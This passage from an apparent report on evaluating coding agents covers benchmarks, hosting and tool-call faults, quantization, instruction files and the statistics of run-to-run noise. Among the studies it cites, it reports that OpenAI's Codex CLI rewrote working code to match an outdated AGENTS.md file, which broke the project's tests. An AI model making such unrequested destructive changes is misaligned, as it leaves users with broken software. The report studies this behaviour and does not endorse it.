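Ordinary tests check whether the code works. FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change, and a language model reviews the code's quality. Another language model adjusts the tests to fit the names the agent chose, to avoid faults like the one in the Pylint task.

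In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to create a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the helper sends its output, only the first line of each warning would follow. The maintainer made this a blocker. Many teams would probably accept the code and never notice, so a failure on FrontierCode isn't always one a user would report.

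The June 2026 scores on the first version, which had 150 tasks, follow the pattern in the table of odds. Opus 4.8 led Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time, by about 15 points on all 150 tasks (51.8% to 37%) and by about 18 on the hardest 100 (34.3% to 16%). On the hardest 50, where both models mostly scored zero, the lead fell to under 10 points (13.4% to 3.8%).

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness. For example, if a report describes a bug in one function and a related function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The agent working on the calendar library failed to do this with the function for subtracting a year.

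| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
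| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

On version 1.1, all eight models were within 11 points of one another. On version 2.0, Opus 5.5 leads Grok 4.7 by 17 points instead of 7, and leads both open-weight models by more than 26. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does slightly better than the far larger Kimi K3, so size alone doesn't explain which models fell behind. Cognition changed the tasks and the grading together, so it's impossible to tell how much of the wider gap comes from tasks that require bigger changes and how much from stricter reviewers.

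Cognition sells SWE-2, which it made by training Kimi K3 further, so it has an interest in how the benchmark ranks models. SWE-2 lost more than half its score on the new version, which doesn't suggest that Cognition designed that version to favor its own model. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the models in the earlier version ran in several different harnesses, so those scores compare each model together with its harness.

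The table doesn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scores about level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Moonshot's own benchmarks. Kimi K3 also looked close to the frontier until the tests got harder, so good results on other benchmarks are weak evidence of how the new model would do on FrontierCode 2.0.

### Private company code

In most company software, unlike in open-source projects, an agent has to learn business rules that nobody has published. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks in private code licensed from companies. In one task, every invoice is going out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and others collect no tax. The agent has to handle each case without taxing exempt customers.

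Each model attempted each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.8% and GPT-6 Astra 33.8%, while the open-weight GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 28.8% and 18.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, came last of the eight models with 16.2%. Private code therefore doesn't automatically favour closed models, even though Opus 5.5 scored 20 points higher than Ergo on Amazon's private tasks.

Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 both ran in Claude Code, so the harness doesn't explain the 10-point gap between them. But 10 points is only 8 of 80 trials. Agents tend to solve or fail the same task repeatedly, so the gap could come from a single task that Fable 5.1 always solved and GLM 5.3 never did. Real-SWE's tasks are probably closer to what companies need than any others here, but ten tasks are too few to show how large the gap is.

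### Whether hard tests exaggerate the gap

FrontierCode 2.0 uses tasks that take an expert 40 hours to prepare, and few programmers spend their day on work like that. Someone who mostly wants small fixes might object that it measures a difference they will never see. Results from Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, partly support this objection. Claude Opus 5 passed 58 of 63 trials on Rails tasks, and Kimi K3 passed 57. A Rails developer who had read only the FrontierCode results would expect Kimi K3 to do much worse.

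The objection is weaker for smaller models. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 65% of the same trials, failing about 22 compared with Opus 5's 5. Ordinary work was easy enough for the largest open-weight model to catch up, but not for Flash. Liu and Han's results are similar. Qwen3.8-27B trailed Opus 5.5 by fewer percentage points on their easier tasks, but the ratio between the two models' failure rates was larger. A hard test can therefore overstate how many extra failures a smaller model will have in routine work, while understating how many times more often it will fail.

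Hard tasks are also worth including for a practical reason. A team that trusts its agent will start giving it larger jobs, and a test made only of last year's small fixes can't show when those jobs become too large. This is a reason to measure hard tasks separately, not to use a hard benchmark's score to predict how the agent will do in an ordinary week.

### Drawing a task set from one's own work

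A team can avoid most of these problems by testing models on changes that its own programmers have already made.

1. Decide what work the test should represent, such as every bug fix and feature merged in the past six months. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, updated its tasks without strict selection criteria, it slightly changed the quantity it was trying to estimate.
2. Sort the changes by kind and draw some at random from each. If people choose from memory, they will pick the interesting bugs.
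3. Restore the project to its state before each change and delete the later history, so that the agent can't look up the answer. Epoch AI does this for SWE-bench Verified and also blocks network access. If the code is public, use changes made after the models' training ended.
4. Give the agent the request that the programmer originally received. Anything the tests require should be in that request or discoverable in the project, a rule that Specific Labs also follows.
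5. Check the tests. They should fail on the old code and pass on the team's own fix. FrontierCode's developers also try a correct solution written in a different way, which should pass, and a lazy, incorrect one, which shouldn't.
6. Remove broken tasks but keep the easy ones. Don't build the set from tasks that the current model failed, because almost any new model will then look better than it is by comparison.
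7. Fix the list before testing the candidates, and weight each kind of task by how common it is.

The weighting can change the measured gap a lot. Suppose a team's 400 changes were 320 small fixes, 60 features and 20 migrations, and the team tests each model on 30 fixes, 20 features and 10 migrations to get enough of the rarer kinds. A small model passes 24, 10 and 1 of them, and a frontier model passes 27, 16 and 5. The raw totals are 35 and 48 out of 60, a gap of about 22 percentage points. Weighted by the team's real mix of work, the pass rates are 72% and 86.5%, a gap of 14.5 points.

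## Setting up each model: hosting, prompts and effort

The maker of a closed model usually runs it for its customers. Whoever hosts an open-weight model has to load its weights onto accelerators and run serving software, which turns the harness's requests into text for the model and the model's output back into tool calls. If the host gets any of this wrong, the agent fails more often, and an evaluator may blame the model.

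Hosting faults can lower a model's score by more than the gap between a frontier model and an open-weight one. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested five open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and changed only the company that hosted them. Every model's score varied by host. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the best of 15 hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's chart.

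Much of that spread came from hosting problems rather than the quality of the answers. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or cut-off replies, or allowed shorter replies than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times, then marked the question wrong. It doesn't normally do this for its published scores, so the spread shows what can happen when an evaluator doesn't read the logs. The hosts also handled the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Hosting is probably at its worst in the week a model comes out, which is also when people most want to compare it.

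*How far behind are open models* argues that poor hosting may inflate the gap on private benchmarks in particular. An evaluator who wants to keep tasks secret may avoid a Chinese developer's service and use a host that promises not to store data. If that host runs the model badly, the model will look worse on private tests than on public ones. This can't explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score on PortBench, though, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers.

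### How a hosting fault breaks tool calls

Before a model reads a conversation, a chat template joins the system prompt, messages and tool results into one long text, with special markers between them. After the model replies, a parser searches the reply for a tool call. Developers train each model on one format, and small departures from it can make the model perform much worse.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an extreme case. An engineer sent about 4,000 test requests to Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on this test, and vLLM produced 218.

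The engineer found three faults. vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template pasted the list's code into the prompt. The parser discarded calls whose ID differed slightly from the expected pattern. After the Kimi team corrected the template, valid calls rose to 1,007.

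Another 318 calls were still invalid, some because the model called tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that restricts the model to the listed tools. Part of Kimi K2's reliability on that service therefore comes from software that isn't included in the model download.

Those bugs are old, but similar ones have affected newer models. In NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2*, Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 tool-call tests on one release of NVIDIA's serving software, and NVIDIA attributed 21 of those failures to the software. On a later release of the software, the model failed only 2.

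Moonshot AI now publishes a test that hosts and their customers can run, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The test first checks the sampling settings, then tries image input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and a full coding benchmark. Some loss of quality shows up only in the long answers. The test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight accelerators each. Moonshot reports widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. It has a commercial reason to say so, but results from Epoch AI and vLLM support its finding.

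### Rounding the parameters

The evidence suggests that quantization, the rounding of a model's parameters to 8 or 4 bits, is usually a minor problem except in very small models, although users often suspect it when an open-weight model disappoints. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compared several sizes of one model family on benchmarks that don't involve agents. One 4-bit format lowered the 375-billion-parameter model's score by 0.6 points and the 32-billion model's by 1.1. Another 4-bit format, meant for personal computers, lowered the 7-billion model's score by 2.1 points and the 3.7-billion model's by 6.9.

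Agents seem to tolerate rounding too. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compared five rounded versions of Qwen models with 27 or 35 billion parameters against the originals. Four of the five came within one successful run of the original. The fifth, Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits, succeeded four more times than its original, which is more likely luck than a benefit of rounding.

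An agent's behaviour can change even when its score stays similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding had a limited effect on how many Python problems agents solved, but it made Mistral's Devstral try its tool less often. The rate fell from 42% to 27% with one rounding method and to 21% with another. This could matter more in a large project, where an agent can't make much progress without running code.

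The safest choice is to test at the precision the user will run. The imec result for Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits is only indirect evidence about the 4-bit version on a gaming card, though these studies suggest the two should perform similarly.

### Context, reply length and sampling

Leaving parameters unrounded can also hurt a model's performance, because the parameters and the context compete for the same memory. *OmniStepBench* (2026) ran 12 open-weight models at 16 bits on a single 96-gigabyte accelerator. Each had a context of only 32,000 tokens, the largest setting that worked for all of them. Rounding a 27-billion-parameter model to 8 bits would have freed 27 gigabytes. *OmniStepBench* acknowledges that its comparison with commercial models measures these particular deployments, not the models' underlying ability.

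Short reply limits cause similar losses, as they did for Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, and several hosts allow less. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that context length and support for standard interfaces varied between hosts of the same model, so an evaluator can't infer the limits from the model's name.

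Sampling settings control how random the model's choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token. Evaluators often use zero to make results more repeatable, but Moonshot recommends 1.0 for Kimi's thinking mode, along with a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. Moonshot found that incorrect sampling settings caused a significant share of the strange benchmark scores that users reported. It now enforces the correct settings on its own service.

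### CAISI's procedure

CAISI avoided most of these problems when it tested GLM-5.2. It downloaded the 8-bit (FP8) weights, which Z.ai seems to serve to its own customers, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It followed the developer's recommendations for context length, reply limit, temperature, top-p, system prompt and thinking, including whether to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. It also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

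Reproducing a published score tests the whole setup at once, so it can catch mistakes that nobody thought to look for. But science and mathematics questions don't normally require tool calls, so a model with a broken parser could reproduce its score on them and still fail as a coding agent. Evaluators of coding agents should also reproduce a coding score or run a tool-call test like Moonshot's.

The harness and the token budget both affect a coding score, which makes it harder to reproduce. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for these reasons.

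Closed models also need setting up. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with certain safety filters switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This makes sense for measuring ability, but a company's programmers would use the models with the filters on.

### Memory limits in the container

The agent's container also needs memory and processor time, whichever model is being tested. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource configurations with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest configuration, which killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

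Crashes explain only part of the difference. With three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4 points, because the agent could now use approaches that hadn't been possible under the limit. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory in a tightly limited container before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics in plain Python and need much less memory.

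A strict container limit could therefore change the gap between two models that tend to use different approaches, even if both get identical containers. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of any lead under 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched. Container limits alone are unlikely to explain gaps of 20 or 30 points on the hardest benchmarks, but they could easily reverse the order of two frontier models.

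### What a project instruction file does

Many projects include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that the harness shows to the agent with every task. The Next.js team, which develops a framework for building websites, tests agents with and without a file that points them to the framework's current documentation. The percentages in the results are consistent with a set of 28 tasks.

| Agent's model | Without the file | With the file |
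|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 86% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 82% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (open-weight) | 75% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (tested in April) | 57% | 75% |

Opus 5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 18 points without the file, but the two tie when they have it. Opus 4.6's score of 75% is probably too low, because Next.js counts tasks added since a model's last test as failures. Seven other older agents also have exactly 75%, so Opus 4.6 may well have passed every task it was given.

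The table probably overstates the benefit of the file. An agent passes a task if any of four attempts succeeds, and the second column adds newly passed tasks to the original score. The file can therefore never lower a score, and an agent that failed a task the first time effectively gets more attempts at it.

Still, a separate experiment suggests that much of the improvement is real. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* tested an agent on features of the company's Next.js framework that were too new to be in the agent's training data. The pass rate rose from 53% to 100% when the instruction file contained an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation. Offering the same documentation as an optional "skill" made no difference, because the agent never opened it in 56% of cases. Telling the agent to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79%. Agents did better when the instruction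 told them to explore the project before reading the documentation.

Ordinary instruction files help much less. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents, including one with a small Qwen model, on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points on average, which could be chance. Files written by a language model slightly lowered success and increased costs by at least 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable benefit, although it couldn't rule out an effect smaller than 10 to 15 points. The Next.js file probably helps more because it supplies facts the model has never seen, while most files describe a project that the agent can explore for itself.

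An outdated instruction file can be worse than no file. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence stopped the rewriting and raised the share of choices that matched the existing code from about 4% to 91%.

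### Small changes to what the model reads

The wording of the task can also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics benchmarks and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The prompt contains only instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. It has no mathematical advice, so some of the loss may have come from correct answers that were hard to grade.

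Other instructions mainly make models write more reasoning. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) told models to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. Six large open-weight models wrote 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning, but agents solved 95.2% of tasks with this instruction and 96.5% without it. The tasks were mostly easy, so the instruction might still help on harder design problems.

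In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left the task text alone and rewrote the project's code without changing what it does. They swapped the branches of conditions, renamed variables and added code that never runs. Each of four models, in each of two harnesses, attempted 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, 20 times per task on the original code and 20 times on rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 runs.

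Success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, but the drop was statistically significant in only 6. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. On one of these tasks, the agent searched for a keyword from the bug report, and unused strings that the researchers had planted misled it. The other three models, all open-weight, lost about 0.3 points on average in the same harness and benchmark, so the rewriting narrowed Opus 4.5's advantage by more than 6 points.

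A gap of a few points may depend on how the programmers happened to write their code. Three tasks caused about two-thirds of Opus 4.5's drop, and Qwen3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent but 5.2 in OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. These results don't show that open-weight models are generally more robust.

### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting, and leaving it at the default can make a model look much weaker than it is. SWE-rebench (2026) reported in December 2025 that gpt-oss-120b nearly doubled its success rate at high effort. The leaderboard's February 2026 table includes the model only in its standard configuration, where it scores 33.3%, the lowest of 34 entries. Qwen3.5-27B, less than a quarter of the size, scores 58.9%. If high effort still nearly doubled gpt-oss-120b's score, the two would be close.

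More effort doesn't always help. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 58.2% at its ordinary setting and 58.6% at extra high, for more than twice the cost per task. Weinberger and Hozez tested two Claude models at three levels on 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with these results:

| Effort | Sonnet 5 solved | Cost per solved task | Opus 5 solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | $1.76 | 17 | $0.75 |
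| High | 19 | $2.32 | 18 | $1.89 |
| Extra high | 17 | $3.00 | 16 | $3.62 |

Opus 5 leads by five tasks at low effort, and Sonnet 5 leads by one at the higher levels. With 25 tasks, a difference of one or two means very little. Sonnet 5's rise from 12 to 19 is harder to dismiss, because at high effort the model solved the same 12 tasks as at low effort, plus seven more. Testing both models only at low effort would overstate the gap between them on these tasks.

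The effort setting may also do nothing. Weinberger and Hozez tried it on seven open-weight models at the hosting company Together AI, and the amount of output didn't reliably increase with the setting. Epoch AI found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, didn't send Amazon's hosting service the right effort setting for gpt-oss-120b, so the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator could record "high effort" for both models in a comparison when only the closed one was reasoning harder.

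### Identical settings or each model's best

Giving every model identical settings seems fair, and it makes it harder for an evaluator to favour one. SWE-rebench followed this policy in September 2025, when it left a GPT-5 result off its leaderboard. That test had kept GPT-5's earlier reasoning in the conversation, an option the other reasoning models didn't have in SWE-rebench's harness. By November, SWE-rebench was keeping earlier reasoning for all OpenAI models.

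However, identical settings can be impossible. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) requested temperature zero for every model, but the services for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected it. Identical settings can also favour one model by accident. On SWE-rebench, DeepSeek-V3.2 uses more than twice as many tokens per task as Claude Opus 4.6 but costs a third less. A token limit high enough for Opus 4.6 could stop DeepSeek-V3.2 partway through a task that it would have finished for less money.

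Using each model's best settings is closer to what a competent user would do, but an evaluator could favour one model by spending more time tuning its settings. Epoch AI also warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the benchmark.

CAISI's compromise is better than either extreme. It gives its models the same simple harness and token budget, but runs GLM-5.2 with the settings its developer recommends. A company can do the same in its own test. The task text, project files, container and spending limit define the job, so they should be the same for every model. Temperature, templates and the handling of earlier reasoning are part of running a model correctly, so they should follow its developer's instructions. Effort could be treated either way, so testing two levels is safer than guessing. If a choice such as including an instruction file changes the gap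 a lot, both results are worth publishing.

### A checklist before the first counted trial

1. Record the exact model version, host, precision, serving software and date.
2. Run the open-weight model on your own servers or use its developer's service. If you need another host, choose one and stop any router from switching to others.
3. Copy the developer's template, sampling settings and rules for keeping earlier reasoning.
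4. Reproduce one published score on ordinary questions and one on coding tasks. If either is clearly too low, find out why before going on.
5. Send a few hundred tool-call requests and read the raw text of any that fail, to see whether the model or the parser made the mistake.
6. Measure the output at the lowest and highest effort levels. If the amount is about the same, the setting probably isn't reaching the model.
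7. Run a small pilot and raise the context and reply limits if trials often reach them.
8. Guarantee each container a fixed amount of memory and set a higher limit for killing it. Three times the recommended amount worked well for Anthropic on Terminal-Bench 2.0.
9. Give every model the same task text and the same instruction file, and check that the file is up to date.
10. Spend equal time tuning each model, use tasks that aren't in the test, and freeze the settings before the test begins.

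## Repeating runs until the difference exceeds the noise

An agent can score differently on two runs even when the model, harness, tasks and settings are identical. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison of two configurations on five tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. After one run, one configuration led by 0.054 on average, entirely because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three more runs of each, the average lead was 0.0035. Both configurations scored 0.800 on that task in each of those three runs, so the original lead came from one unusually bad attempt.

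The extra runs exposed the mistake, but they couldn't show whether the two configurations would also tie on five other tasks.

### Which tasks and which run

A pass rate is uncertain because the evaluator could have drawn different tasks and because the agent could have done better or worse on the same tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source of uncertainty data noise and the second prediction noise, though task noise and run noise are easier to remember.

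Someone who only cares about the tasks in the benchmark needs to consider only run noise, but someone choosing a model for future work also has to consider task noise. *New Report*, from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

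The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, roughly how far a measured pass rate tends to fall from the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for a pass rate p on n independently drawn tasks with one trial each:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error covers both the noise between runs and the noise from the choice of tasks. The true rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B passed 44% of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, so its standard error is 7.4 points, and its pass rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 59%. Its two runs gave almost identical results, which makes the measurement look much more precise than it is, because both runs used the same tasks and so couldn't show any noise from the choice of tasks.

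Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and their results show how large each part can be. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a pass rate of 63.5% on 500 tasks. The ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which is the run noise. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total, so the task noise is about 1.9 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the run noise to about 0.35 points but leaves the task noise unchanged. Reporting only the 0.35 would make the score look more than five times as precise as it is.

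Task noise makes up about three-quarters of the variance for Devstral-2. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar share, 78%, in repeated runs of 87 tasks with a Claude Sonnet agent.

Wang criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals on run noise alone, although the benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task. Repeated trials make a model's score on those tasks more stable, but they don't add new tasks. An evaluator who runs 90 tasks five times each and puts n = 450 into the formula will get a standard error that is too small.

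### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models attempt different tasks, the variance of the gap between them (the square of its standard error) is the sum of the variances of their scores. If they attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, so much of the task noise cancels:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the same tasks tend to be hard for both models, which is usually the case. Wang compared many pairs of models with similar scores on SWE-bench Verified and found that the standard error of the gap was about the same as that of a single model's score. Without pairing, it would have been about 40% larger.

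Pairing also makes reruns more useful. Reruns do little to improve the estimate of one model's pass rate, because task noise dominates it, but they can make a paired comparison between two similar models much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models need to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging many answers per problem together lower the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

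The benefit may be smaller for coding agents. HumanEval problems don't involve a project or tools, and Wang's evidence for averaging on SWE-bench Verified comes from training checkpoints that started from the same model. Rival models probably differ more than those checkpoints in which tasks they can do.

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare paired passes and failures. Suppose a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model each attempt the same 100 tasks once, with these invented results:

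| | Smaller model passes | Smaller model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model passes | 60 | 18 |
| Frontier model fails | 6 | 16 |

The frontier model passes 78 tasks and the smaller one 66. The test ignores the 76 tasks on which they agree, because those tasks give no evidence about which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 24 tasks would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, is

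p = 2 × [C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 6)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.023

This is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. A test that treated the two sets of results as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.06 and fail to detect the difference.

The same pass rates can also give a weaker result. If the frontier model alone had passed 30 tasks and the smaller model alone 18, the scores would still be 78 and 66, but p would be about 0.11. The evaluator therefore has to keep the result for every task, because two published pass rates aren't enough to run the test.

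Both models must also receive exactly the same task. Jarmak had to abandon a planned paired comparison because one configuration would have received a modified copy of the project and the other would have received the original, even though the task names matched.

Tasks from the same project can cause a different problem, because a model that struggles with one Django bug may struggle with the next. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error three times too small on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) used McNemar's test on coding tasks, but also averaged the differences within each project and counted the projects where each side did better.

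McNemar's test takes one result per task from each model. With several attempts per task, an evaluator can instead subtract one model's pass rate from the other's on each task and average the differences. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) did this with eight attempts per task. To estimate the uncertainty, it resampled its tasks with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the average each time. Each resample kept all eight attempts at a task together, which avoided treating them as eight separate tasks.

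### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of run noise in coding agents. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trials. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

Those figures compare extremes, so they overstate how much two runs typically differ. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two runs of the same configuration would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. A new model that beats its predecessor by 2 points in a single run might therefore be no better.

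Setting the temperature to zero left the standard deviation the same or larger in all six combinations of model and harness. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other, while Devstral-2's scores barely changed. Comparing those two models at temperature zero would therefore have changed the measured gap without reducing the noise.

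Runs differ at temperature zero because the arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. Accelerators round their results, and the rounding can depend on which other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that choice.

Runs diverge very early in a trial. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1.0, and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second searched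 the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early and many still reach the same result, so early divergence alone can't explain why results differ. Divergence matters mostly on tasks that are borderline for the model. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A set with many borderline tasks will give noisier scores than one where the model's result is nearly always the same.

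The number of runs needed for each model depends on the standard deviation between runs (sd) and the size of the gap:

runs per model ≈ 16 × sd² / gap²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, 9 runs of each model give an 80% chance of a significant result if the real gap is 2 points. For the same chance, a 1-point gap takes 36 runs of each model, and a 10-point gap takes one. These counts account only for run noise, so they apply only to establishing which model is better on those 500 tasks.

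Frontier models, which that experiment didn't include, aren't necessarily steadier. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications, ran several closed models three times each. The standard deviation of the benchmark's grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8. EvoWeb ran each open-weight model only once, so its results can't show whether those models were noisier.

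### Fifty-two runs of one task

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated one task many times to study run noise. The agent gets a working program that uses details such as the airline, route and departure time to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Its task is to improve the predictions. It can run up to 40 experiments, training on 100,000 flights from 2005 and checking the results on 100,000 flights from 2006. The researchers then score its final program on another million flights from 2006 that the agent never sees.

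The score is the AUC, the probability that the program rates a random late flight as more likely to be late than a random punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the original program scores 0.7148. Unlike a pass/fail result, the AUC can show small differences between two working solutions.

An initial study tried six harnesses with six hosted open-weight models, three times each. The researchers then chose three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) and ran each 52 times with GLM-5.3 Flash and 52 times with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. They later ran the same harnesses 52 times each with the larger GLM-5.3. The prompt, data, computing budget and type of machine stayed the same. The results below leave out the few runs that broke the task's data rules or produced a program that couldn't be scored.

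For the median configuration of the two Flash models, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0107. The average scores of all six configurations differed by at most 0.0095, so rerunning a configuration could easily change its score by more than switching configurations would change the average. Almost none of this variation came from the scoring, since retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

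GLM-5.3 averaged 0.7471 and GLM-5.3 Flash 0.7380. With about 150 runs of each model, the 0.0091 lead was 7.1 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But with only one run of each, the smaller model would have come out ahead 28% of the time overall, 35% in OpenCode and 15% in pi.

The median standard deviation for GLM-5.3 Flash was 0.0104, so the rule gives

16 × 0.0104² / 0.0091² ≈ 21 runs of each model

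Differences between harnesses were even harder to detect:

| Comparison | Difference in score | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best and worst harness with GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness with GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

These numbers apply when you need convincing evidence of a difference, but weaker evidence is enough if you just have to pick a model. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging seven runs of each model would put GLM-5.3 ahead about 95% of the time.

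A user who only wants a good program needs even fewer runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the effect of making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the one that did best on the flights the agent could check. This raised the median score on the hidden flights by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model. Ten attempts raised it by 0.0136. The lowest scores improved much more than the highest, so most of the benefit came from avoiding bad attempts.

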